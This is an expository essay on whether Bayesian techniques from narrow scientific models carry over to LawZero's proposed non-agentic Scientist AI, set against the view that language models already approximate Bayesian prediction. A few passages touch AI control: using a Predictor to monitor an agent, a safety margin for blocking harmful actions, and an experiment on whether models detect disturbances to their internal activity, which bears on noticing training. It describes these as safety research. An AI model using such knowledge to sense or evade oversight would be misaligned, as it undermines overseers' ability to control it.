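# Whether techniques from domain-specific Bayesian models transfer to a general question-answering world model

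## What a domain-specific Bayesian model is, and what a general one would have to do

A domain-specific Bayesian model is a statistical model of one subject, such as the proteins in a cell or the faults in an engine. It has a fixed list of variables and a set of rival explanations for how those variables behave. It uses data to calculate a probability for each explanation, then answers a question by averaging the explanations' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Scientists have long used such models and more recently have trained neural networks to do the slow parts of the calculation.

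A general question-answering world model would do the same for any meaningful statement in any subject. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, want to build one called the Scientist AI. They intend it to be non-agentic, meaning that it would estimate probabilities and pursue no goals of its own. Much of the plan relies on techniques that researchers developed for narrow models. Those techniques benefit considerably from being applied to a narrow subject, and a general model would have to get the same benefits another way or work without them.

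### A question about two proteins

Suppose a biologist has measured proteins A and B in many cells and found that they rise and fall together. Perhaps A causes B. Or perhaps some shared cause drives both. The biologist wants to know whether raising A in the lab would raise B. (The numbers here are only illustrative.)

The prior is the probability of each theory before the data come in. Let it be 0.5 for both. The likelihood is the probability that a theory gives to the data the biologist actually saw, say 0.3 if A causes B and 0.2 if the two share a cause. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales, so that the results add up to one:

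P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

For "A causes B" the product is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and for the shared cause it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The products sum to P(data) = 0.25, and dividing each by that sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 for "A causes B" and 0.4 for the shared cause. A posterior probability is how strongly the biologist should believe a theory after seeing the data.

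Now for the question itself. If A causes B, raising A raises B with probability 0.9. If they share a cause, the probability is only 0.2, since B sometimes goes up for other reasons. The posterior predictive is the average of these answers, each weighted by the posterior of its theory:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Someone who kept only the likelier theory would have answered 0.9, which is far too confident for such weak evidence. Running the experiment would then change the weight on "A causes B" from 0.6 to about 0.87 if B rises, or to about 0.16 if it does not.

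Both theories could be wrong. B might cause A, in which case raising A does nothing to B. Neither theory includes this possibility, so more data can only shift probability between two wrong explanations, and the posteriors will still sum to one. Statisticians call this misspecification. The biologist can fix it by adding the missing theory, but only if someone thinks of it.

### What the domain supplies

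Here somebody gave the biologist two theories. In causal structure learning, a computer searches for the theories instead. Each candidate is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. The search needs a list of variables to start from. In the protein case, the list comes from the measuring instrument, which records one column of data per protein. Even with the list fixed, the number of candidates can be enormous. Without hidden causes, two proteins allow three causal graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18.

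A specialist can also use the list to write a sensible prior, because there are few enough arrows to judge each one. A biologist who knows that A binds to the gene for B might start at 0.8 for "A causes B" instead of 0.5. With the same data, the posterior becomes 0.86 and the answer to the question becomes 0.80. The prior therefore matters a lot when there is little data.

With 4 × 10^18 graphs, nobody can do the averaging directly. Amortized inference instead uses computation up front to train a neural network once, after which the network gives approximate posterior answers quickly. The network can learn from either a computable score or a simulator. The score is the prior times the likelihood for any graph the network proposes. In the example the scores were 0.15 and 0.10, so we can tell that one theory is 1.5 times as probable as the other without computing the total. A GFlowNet, the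 kind of network that Bengio's group favours, learns to build graphs step by step so that each turns up in proportion to its score. A simulator is a program that generates artificial data from a theory the researchers chose, so they know the right answer in advance.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often things turn out true. It can be checked in a specific domain when the domain supplies repeated outcomes of the same kind. A single experiment cannot show that a probability of 0.62 was wrong, but a laboratory can test several hundred protein pairs to which the model gave roughly 0.62 and check whether about 62% of them responded.

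### How the Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio's group has described the design three times, with different parts each time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories and produces a posterior over them. The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. In the protein case, the world model would produce the 0.6 and the 0.4, and the inference machine would produce the 0.62.

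In this version, a theory's length determines its prior probability, and no specialist writes the prior. The probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory in some chosen language, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The world model would also serve as the simulator, generating artificial examples to train the inference machine, in principle with little need for real data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat easier than it is, because people wrote down the rules of Go and nobody has to learn them from data. They concede that this approach has generally done less well where a system must learn its world model.

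A later non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between an estimator, which assigns probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning. Only the estimator has to meet a strict standard of neutrality. The generator may produce misleading arguments because the estimator checks them. The causal world model, which was previously a separate part, is now implicit in the estimator, and the generator expresses parts of it in a form people can inspect.

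The current version is the most mathematical. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the estimator has become the Predictor and the generator the Explainer. The Predictor's target is a posterior probability:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records, x is the context of the query and y is the statement in question. The Predictor can estimate the probability of y in one pass. It can also use the Explainer, which proposes a few unobserved statements relevant to the query. The Predictor then samples truth values for those statements, estimates the probability of y under each sample, and averages the results.

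Suppose the query is whether protein B will rise if the biologist raises protein A. The Explainer proposes the statement "A causes B", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.6, so it comes out true in about sixty of a hundred draws. The Predictor puts the chance of a rise at 0.9 in the draws where the statement is true and 0.2 in those where it is false. Averaged over all the draws, the chance that B rises is about 0.62.

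The arithmetic is the same as before, but the source of the weights has changed. In the 2025 design, the world model was to supply a posterior over theories, which the inference machine would use. In the 2026 design, the Predictor supplies both the weight of each explanation and the answer that follows from it. The Explainer only selects which explanations to consider; Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, not as a separate source of truth. If the Predictor's model of how proteins work is wrong, no other part of the system contains a better one.

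### Statements in place of a list of variables

A protein model has columns of measurements, whereas the 2026 design has statement-variables, which are true-or-false variables each named by a sentence. One example from Bengio and colleagues is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" does not qualify, because it is neither true nor false, but the statement that Yoshua uttered "Hello!" does. Mathematics and computer code also qualify, and queries can join statements with "and" and "not". The list of variables is therefore endless, and no one writes it out beforehand.

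Most of the available data are text, and people write many false things. LawZero addresses this with contextualization, which means rewriting the training text so that a claim appears as something somebody said. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society asserts in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model would train on that sentence as it stands. The Predictor would instead train on a record that the claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim is. The claim itself becomes an unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data.

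Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would come to repeat the claim, while one trained on contextualized data would treat each new copy mainly as evidence about the people who write such things.

Every record must take the "somebody said" form unless it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A biologist's readings of A and B could go in as facts, but the sentence "A causes B" in the biologist's published article would have to go in as a claim the biologist made. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the Explainer must include x itself among the statements it proposes, so that the Predictor has to assess whether x is true. Bengio and colleagues say they are assuming that the words in these statements will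 keep their ordinary meaning inside the system.

The boundary is less clear than the rule suggests. The paper's own example of a verified fact, that the Earth orbits the Sun, is a very well supported theory rather than a single measurement or a theorem. The paper allows the designers of the rewriting process to treat some scientific statements as facts, so someone will have to decide which ones, and in contested fields that decision would resemble a specialist's prior.

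The domain's other advantages also weaken in a general model. For two proteins, a computer can evaluate the likelihood directly. Theories and data about the wider world mention only some of the relevant variables, so even the likelihood requires a sum over the rest. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the inference machine could estimate it, but the score used for training would then itself be an estimate from a network still in training. A general model would also have to handle events that happen only once, such as whatever happens in Montreal on January 1st, 2030, and statements that may never get a confirmed answer, such as those about what a person intended.

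### What exists so far

By early 2025, researchers had built narrow versions by using GFlowNets and related methods to generate causal models of data and sample them roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues cite this work as support for the world model, but they note that researchers had explored these methods only on domain-specific theories whose descriptions were short enough for a neural network much smaller than a frontier AI model to generate. They add that researchers had yet to show how to scale the methods further.

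That caveat contains two separate limits, one on how long a theory is and one on how many domains it covers. A full model of a living cell would be long but belong to one domain, while the law of supply and demand is short and applies to many. Success with longer theories in biology would lift the limit on length, but we still wouldn't know what happens when there is no fixed list of variables.

Most of what LawZero has published about the Scientist AI is specification. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but does not report training anything on one. The Predictor is not supposed to start from a pre-trained language model, although Bengio and colleagues say that experiments that do could provide evidence about the approach. LawZero's announcement of the paper,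 *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions proposed experiments but no results.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is underway and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero's research page showed no trained Predictor in late November 2026, but it also left out the 2026 safety paper, so it is a poor guide to what the organisation has done. Money has been less of an obstacle since September, when LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The only public date for a working system comes from Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026, which reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027.

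### Procedure, performance and guarantee

People who say a technique "carries over" from narrow models to a general one may mean its procedure, its performance or its guarantee. They often misunderstand each other when they argue because they mean different ones.

A technique's procedure transfers if researchers can follow the same steps in the new setting. For amortized inference, those steps are writing down a training objective, training a network on it and reading off probabilities. The performance transfers if the answers are about as accurate as before. The guarantee transfers if the conditions of the mathematical result behind it still hold.

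All of these are easy to check in the protein example. The biologist can train a network, work out 0.62 by hand and see how close the network comes. There is also a theorem that, for the objectives Bengio and colleagues discuss in 2025, a network with exactly zero training error gives exactly the posterior.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfectly trained network matches the posterior, so the network's predictions can still fail if the posterior is wrong about the world. If B in fact causes A, for example, the network still returns 0.62, and the proteins do not respond. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define an honest Predictor as one that tracks Pₙ, and they accept that Pₙ can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are too few or the model is misspecified.

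Conversely, a language model trained on thousands of biology papers might give good probabilities for protein questions with no theorem to support them. Anyone with enough computing power could train a network to assign probabilities to English sentences, but a falling training error would not by itself show that the probabilities were any good.

A general system's performance is also harder to measure. Researchers test amortized inference on small problems by comparing its results with the exact answer, but nobody can work out Pₙ by hand for statements about the whole world, and the 2026 paper calls it an intractable target in general. Researchers would instead have to compare the system's probabilities with actual outcomes, where those ever become known, or look for contradictions among its answers.

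The guarantee now depends on more conditions. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident answers the posterior does not support become rare as training goes on, but they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will actually ask. They also assume that the system can consider at least one correct causal model. They argue that it can because the models can be programs of any length, in words, mathematics or code, and every known scientific model can take such a form. That is a reasonable defence against leaving out the right theory, but it does not help much if the Explainer never proposes that theory.

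## The case that the techniques carry over

Bengio and his co-authors argue that the hard part of Bayesian modelling is calculation, which is much the same problem in every subject. They say that a theory of how the world works is short, and that a network can learn to draw answers from it using computing power in place of real data. They also argue that training has one correct endpoint, that language supplies the variables, and that limits on computing power steer the system toward a suitable kind of theory for each subject. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

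### Short theories and long calculations

Go has short rules, but playing it well takes a large network because nobody can search through all the games that might follow from a position. Bengio and colleagues see the same pattern in physics. The equations are so short that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, yet using them to predict the properties of molecules takes a large network or simulations that need a great deal of computation.

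Even a small causal model can answer far more questions than it has parameters. Suppose a model has twenty true-or-false variables, each with at most two direct causes. Once the causal links are specified, each variable needs at most four probabilities, one for each combination of its causes, so eighty are enough for the whole model. A question can be about any one variable, with each of the other nineteen given as true, given as false, or left unmentioned. There are about 23 billion such questions, and the same eighty probabilities determine the answers to all of them.

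The answers contain no more information than the model does, since a short program could find any of them by adding up every case. But that program gets slow, because twenty yes-or-no variables already give about a million cases and each new variable doubles the number. The best part of the argument is that a network has to be large to answer quickly, so its extra size need not come from extra observations of the world.

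Bengio and Hu argue in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that a world model must stay compact, because a large one would overfit the limited real data. The inference network can be as large as the available compute allows, because it trains on an unlimited supply of questions put to the world model. On this view, the length of the leading theories determines how much real data the system needs. Bengio and colleagues point out that Wikipedia, and even all the world's scientific publications, are small next to the text that companies use to train language models.

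Go is a favorable example, though, because the board starts empty and the rules describe everything there is to know. The world also has a current state, which can't be derived from the laws of physics alone. A general system therefore needs a vast number of particular facts, such as who runs the Bank of Canada. The comparison with Wikipedia is a reasonable reply, because Wikipedia is mostly particular facts and is still small. So a model of everything would be long, but far shorter than a table of answers to every question.

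### When nobody supplies the rules

Bengio and colleagues concede that model-based methods have done worse when they must learn the world model. They suggest that the learned models may not have been rich enough, and that efficient methods for reasoning about unobserved variables arrived only recently. They add that such systems can fail when a model trained in the usual way settles on one account of the world that includes rare errors. Anything trained inside that model can then find "false treasures", strategies that work only because of an error.

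In Go, a player may not retake a stone at once if that would restore the previous position. A system learning the game from records might miss this rule, because the only evidence for it is that no one ever makes the move. If it did, it would simulate millions of games containing the illegal move, and more computation would only improve its play under the wrong rules.

The Bayesian remedy is to keep both versions of the rules. If the records leave a 50% chance that the move is legal, it is illegal in half the simulated games, and a strategy that depends on it looks risky. This works only when the surviving theories disagree about the error. Critics suspect that purely simulated data would leave out some of the messy, unwritten detail of real life, an error that all the theories would share. Bengio and colleagues allow for adding real data, which should help but also brings back some of the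 need for data that the argument was supposed to remove.

The argument from Go supports the 2025 design more directly than the one LawZero is now pursuing, which no longer has a separate compact model to generate the practice questions. The 2026 Predictor serves as both world model and inference machine, a combination Bengio and Hu called an Achilles' heel of language models. The prior still favours short theories, and the Explainer puts some of the intermediate reasoning into words. In place of the argument from Go, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that a Predictor cannot be accurate with reasonable efficiency by memorising facts, so it will have to learn general principles such as Newton's *f = ma*. That is plausible, but it applies to any network that predicts well, including an ordinary language model.

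### What a single optimum guarantees

Bengio has become more careful in his claims about convergence. In *AI Scientists*, he wrote that larger networks trained for longer are "guaranteed" to converge toward the Bayesian answers, citing examples from narrow problems such as causal graphs and small tables of data. In 2025, he and his co-authors added an exception for questions whose premise has probability zero. A conditional probability is the probability of the premise and answer together divided by the probability of the premise, so for these questions it is zero divided by zero, which has no definite value.

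In the 2026 paper, convergence is an explicit assumption. Bengio and colleagues write the separate requirement of a single minimum, for a training objective J and a Predictor Q, as:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 whenever Q ≠ Pₙ

The requirement fixes where the lowest point is. It does not imply that training will get there.

It also doesn't limit the error along the way. Suppose J is the squared difference between a network's answer and the posterior, averaged over a million questions. A network that is off by 0.001 on every question scores 0.000001. A network that is off by 0.9 on one question and exactly right on the rest scores 0.00000081, which is better despite the one badly wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that overconfident answers can survive on rare questions and that the error rate need not fall steadily as computation grows.

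Critics have asked how anyone would know that training had reached the true optimum, and not some distant point that scores almost as well. A decent partial answer is that the lowest achievable error for a GFlowNet is zero, so researchers can see how far the error still has to fall. In most machine learning, nobody knows the lowest achievable error.

But they can measure the error only on the theories they try. In the protein example, a GFlowNet that has only ever built "A causes B" can match that theory's score perfectly. It would show no error on anything it generates and would answer 0.9, although the right answer is 0.62. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They propose giving the system every theory that scientists have already written down. That would keep it from missing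 known theories, but it could still miss theories nobody has thought of.

For smaller errors, they propose a safety margin. If the designers know that the Predictor is within 0.03 of the posterior, and they want to block any action with more than a 0.05 probability of harm, they can approve only actions whose predicted probability of harm is below 0.02. The arithmetic is sound, but the designers need a way to find the error bound, which is 0.03 in this example. In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he has a recipe for training the system to estimate its own uncertainty. The 2026 paper leaves measuring this kind of error to future work.

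A unique optimum is still worth having because no Predictor can score better than the posterior, however much computation is spent searching for one. With many other training objectives, a system with enough computing power can find a solution that scores better than the one its designers wanted.

### A vocabulary for every subject

A protein model gets its variables from the measuring instrument, but a general question-answering model has to define them in sentences. The same kind of sentence can describe something in the data or something nobody has observed. Because people build sentences out of familiar words, a network that has learned the language can also handle statements that weren't in its training data. Existing language models are the main evidence that a network can learn to do this.

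Bengio and colleagues also argue formally that their design keeps all of a language model's predictive power. For any opening words, they can define a statement that is true if the text continues with a particular next word, whatever comes after it. The Predictor's probabilities for such statements would match a language model's next-word probabilities, so a Predictor that met its training target would have to capture as much about language as a language model does. They present this as possible in principle and have not tested it in training.

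They also say that knowing a language is different from knowing what is true. A network might interpret "A causes B" as "biologists would agree that A causes B", which would predict biologists' articles very well. They reply that one fact can explain measurements, translations and many people's claims, so the literal reading explains the data more simply. This argument is convincing in biology, where experiments sometimes contradict the experts. In history, where there are few direct measurements, the two readings would fit the data almost equally well.

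Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs verified facts mainly to learn what a factual statement looks like, so a theorem can help it answer questions about psychology. If this failed to generalise, he said, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would be the safe way to fail. A network that had learned to read "true" as "biologists would agree" would instead give confident answers to a slightly different question. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for this with paraphrases, translations, and paired questions about whether a claim is true and whether somebody made it.

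Some critics think the approach fails because it needs a formal language that maps onto reality, which researchers have tried for decades to build. The 2026 design avoids that problem by using ordinary sentences, but this invites the objection that ordinary sentences are too ambiguous to have definite probabilities.

The best reply is to average over the ambiguity too. Suppose that on January 1st, 2030, Montreal has a 0.05 chance of proper rain and a 0.10 chance of only drizzle. The probability that it rains there that day is 0.15 if drizzle counts and 0.05 if it doesn't. With equal weight on the two readings, the system would return 0.10. That's a sensible number, but a user who sees only the 0.10 can't tell how much of the uncertainty is about the weather and how much is about the word "rains".

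### Why chemistry exists beside quantum physics

Nobody has to divide the world into domains by hand if the last step of this argument is right. In the 2025 design, the inference machine estimates the likelihood of the data under each theory. For a large molecule, calculating that likelihood from quantum physics takes more computation than anyone can complete. Bengio and colleagues expect a network with limited computing power to underestimate it, because a detailed theory concentrates its probability on a few configurations and a rough calculation will miss them.

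Suppose the true likelihood under quantum physics is 0.3 but the network estimates it at only 0.03, while it correctly evaluates the likelihood under a rougher chemical theory at 0.1. With equal priors, the chemical theory gets about 77% of the weight. For a small enough system, the network could do the quantum calculation accurately, and quantum physics would get more weight. For still larger systems, biology would displace chemistry in the same way. A general model would in effect rediscover the domain-specific models as it needed them, which would be an attractive answer to the question of transfer.

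Unfortunately, the same mechanism can favor a false theory because it is easy to evaluate. A false theory with a likelihood of 0.05 would also beat the 0.03. Chemists kept their approximations because experiments supported them. The likelihood also tests theories against data, but only as well as the network can calculate it.

This step is also in tension with the argument about convergence. The exact posterior would give quantum physics 75% of the weight in this example, so extra computation should move the system away from chemistry. The useful division of labour between the sciences then departs from the posterior that training is meant to approach. Bengio and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they write that the choice of theory should depend on context, and in 2026 they describe the aim as approximating the posterior with bounded computation. That aim is coherent, but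 it means that closeness to the exact posterior cannot be the only measure of success. They support the step with the example of the sciences themselves, and report no experiment in which a trained network sorted theories this way.

### Learning causes without acting

A more theoretical objection is that no system can learn causes from a fixed dataset. A correlation between two proteins fits several causal graphs, and it can also result from biased sampling. When two causal graphs predict the same observations, more observations can't distinguish them, so their relative probability stays what it was in the prior. Some critics conclude that an AI has to act on the world to discover new causes, as in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward.

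They are right about passive observation. But the Scientist AI's data would also include records of experiments that people have run, and some causal assumptions are easy to obtain. For example, the 2026 design rules out models in which a cause comes after its effect. People's descriptions of causes are also a useful guide, since people are usually right about what causes what in everyday matters.

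On questions where nobody has run experiments, the system might do little more than index what people already believe. Bengio answers that it can help choose the next experiment. A good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reduce the uncertainty between theories, and people could then run the most informative one. Critics reply that a system that explores for itself will learn faster. They may well be right, since Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to fully absorb new results. He expects to borrow a solution from the companies already working on continual learning.

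Publishing a forecast about people can change what they do, a problem that protein models do not have. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the system forecast as if its answer would have no effect. Critics objected that this produces forecasts for a slightly different world from the one in which people use them. The 2026 paper's better method is to look for a forecast that remains correct once it is public. For example, if publishing a probability q that a candidate will win changes the real probability to 0.3 + 0.5q, then publishing 0.6 makes the real probability 0.6, so that forecast is consistent. Other cases have several consistent forecasts or none, and the designers then need an explicit rule for choosing what to publish.

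### Building on language-model training

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero can reuse most of what AI companies have developed, including network architectures, training methods and raw text. Only the training objective and the way the data is presented would change. He considers the training closer to a language model's first stage, in which it learns to predict text, than to reinforcement learning, and he doesn't expect it to cost much more. A company that wanted a Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would pay roughly double, because it would have to train both.

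The procedure should transfer without much trouble. The guarantee is harder to keep, because Bengio's mathematics requires training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model on the new objective would be far cheaper, and Bengio thinks it might work, but it would lose the guarantee.

LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune a larger existing model and track whether deception falls while ability stays the same.

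The second comparison has already run into a problem. Bengio said that most of the open-weight models his team tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. A lower score after training on the Scientist AI objective would therefore be hard to interpret, unless researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on ordinary text for the same length of time.

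LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale. The announcement contained no results. The one experiment on LawZero's research page tested existing language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not involve a Predictor or any attempt to approximate a posterior.

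## The case that large language models make them unnecessary

LawZero wants to change the training objective of language models. A rival view is that training a network to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text already teaches it what researchers build by hand with the narrow techniques. If so, nobody needs to write a prior, list the variables or train a GFlowNet, because a large enough language model will answer the biologist's question about two proteins and everyone else's questions too. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, rejects this view but notes that scaling up language models has drawn unprecedented commercial investment.

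### Hand-built knowledge and cheap computation

The historical argument for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to build in what they know about a subject, because it helps in the short run and because they plan as if computing power were fixed. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, general methods gain enough of it to overtake hand-built ones.

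Sutton's argument applies to a specialist's prior and a hand-made list of variables, but not to amortized inference, which uses computation to produce answers and works the same way in every subject. Bengio could cite Sutton's essay in support of it. The argument therefore counts against hand-written priors, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction is the general method that will win. It is also weak where data are scarce, since more computation can't replace an experiment that nobody has run.

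### Why predicting mixed text leads to Bayes' rule

The mathematical argument is better. Suppose a training set contains logs from two laboratories, half from each, and the logs aren't labeled by laboratory. Every entry is either "up" or "down". In the first laboratory 90% of entries are "up", and in the second 20% are. (These numbers are again illustrative.) A network reads a log that begins "up, up" and must give a probability that the next entry is also "up".

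Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probability equals the true frequency, which here is the share of logs beginning "up, up" that continue with another "up":

(0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.87

Bayes' rule gives the same number. After two "up" entries, the posterior probability of the first laboratory is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04), or about 0.95, and averaging the two laboratories' predictions with that weight gives 0.87. Nobody told the network that there were two laboratories. It has to behave as if it had inferred which one it was reading, because any other answer would make its predictions worse. In general, if every document comes from some hidden source z, the best possible prediction is a sum over sources:

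p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | z, text so far) × p(z | text so far)

A large language model's prediction is a posterior predictive distribution that averages over sources of text, where a scientist's would average over theories. The prior probability of each source is how often it appears in the training data.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this to explain how a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. One prompt in the paper states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another's, so the prompt is unlike the training text. Xie and colleagues proved that the best guess still becomes the right one as examples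 accumulate, provided each example adds more evidence about the source than the odd format removes. The weight on every wrong source then shrinks exponentially. In the laboratory example, ten entries from the first laboratory typically move the odds to about 95,000 to one in its favour.

They also trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger networks did better even when their training error was the same. A later article, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), similarly reports that the learning procedures transformers carry out within a prompt converge to Bayesian estimators as the networks get bigger.

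### A posterior over authors

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Xie and colleagues suppose that the network fits its training distribution exactly, that the mixture includes the right source, and that each source is a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a word at each step. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, and that it doesn't show that training itself is a Bayesian update. The second point matters for the comparison with the Scientist AI, because Bengio's target, Pₙ, is conditional on the entire dataset, while the network in the theorem updates only on its prompt.

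A bigger problem is that the posterior is about what a text will say next rather than whether the claim is true. Suppose a hundred articles state that protein A causes B, all relying on one early experiment, and ten later articles report better experiments that found no effect. When a new article is about to state its conclusion, a perfect next-word predictor assigns a probability of about 0.91 to "A causes B". That is the right probability for the text, but a biologist who weighed the experiments would give the claim itself a much lower one. Training on more text from the same sources would only make the 0.91 more precise.

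A decent reply is that predicting text well sometimes requires knowing what is true. For example, the next reading in a laboratory's log depends on the proteins, not on the literature. A user can also ask the model what a careful review of the evidence would conclude. This should work when careful reviewers have written about similar questions, but it helps much less when those reviewers are mistaken or nobody has investigated.

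The frequency of text can distort a language model's answer even when only one answer is correct. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, a 2024 article, analyses a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further on. Only one decoding is correct, so how common it is as a sentence should not matter. But a language model's estimate of how well each decoding fits is slightly off. If it gives 0.99 to the correct decoding and 0.01 to a near miss that is a thousand times more common in English, multiplying fit by frequency gives the correct decoding a probability of only about 0.09.

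### Whether real models update this way

One test of a Bayesian predictor doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Its present prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after one more piece of evidence of the same kind, weighted by their probabilities, which is called the martingale property. In the laboratory example, the present prediction is 0.87. Another "up" would raise it to 0.89 and a "down" would lower it to 0.70, and 0.87 × 0.89 + 0.13 × 0.70 is 0.87 after rounding. Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this property in controlled experiments with simple random data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) starts from that result. The review *Everything Is Prediction* adds that real models change their predictions when the examples in a prompt are reordered, although the order carries no information.

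Supporters of scale can point to evidence that larger models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested how models changed their probabilities when given new evidence. For example, a model gave the odds that someone's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare, before and after being told that this person prefers social observers. The paper compared the change in the odds with the change that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own likelihoods. Across five model families and 6,460 such comparisons, agreement rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.906.

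Yet every model updated too little on the evidence. For the largest Qwen model, with about 15 billion parameters, the slope was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three. Smaller models were mostly worse. Imran and colleagues suspect this shortfall is related to their evidence phrases being much less probable as text than the authors' names, which would make it partly a measurement artifact. *BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and Samanta, 2026) tested seven models of up to 70 billion parameters over several turns of conversation and also found that larger models did better, but the updates matched the exact posterior only occasionally.

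### ProteinWorld

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), an October study from the University of Oxford, provides the most favourable evidence for the language-model view. Its main test, ProteinWorld, is a set of invented worlds in which a model must identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The proteins are new, so a model can't have read about them.

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. They used a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept at their own stated odds but that together lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Anyone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.23 to receive 1. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control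 at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because controlling at least 75% means controlling at least 70%.

The researchers tried ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, meeting a stricter threshold can't be more probable than meeting a looser one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model. The separate-conversation figure slightly overstates the models' inconsistency, because the researchers counted any deviation as a violation and sampled the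 answers with some randomness. The single-conversation rates understate it, since a model that can see it gave an event 35% only has to subtract that from 100 to get the probability of the opposite.

For the main test they built five worlds, each with eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six available experiments. Every protein served once as the right answer, for forty runs in all. The prompt contained a prior, the exact probability distribution of every attribute for every protein, the rules linking attributes to experimental results, and the results so far. After each experiment the model had to state its posterior. Filbry and colleagues measured its distance from the exact posterior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

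KL = Σ p(protein) × log [p(protein) / q(protein)]

Here p is the exact posterior and q is the model's answer. The result is zero when they agree and gets large when the model nearly rules out a protein that the evidence still supports.

In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In an example with four proteins, the measured value has a likelihood of 0.354 under Xylocorein and about 0.012 under Nebulase, and the other two are effectively excluded. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. When Gemma 4 answered immediately, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, a divergence of about 0.32 from the posterior. When it could reason in writing first, it gave 0.967 and 0.033.

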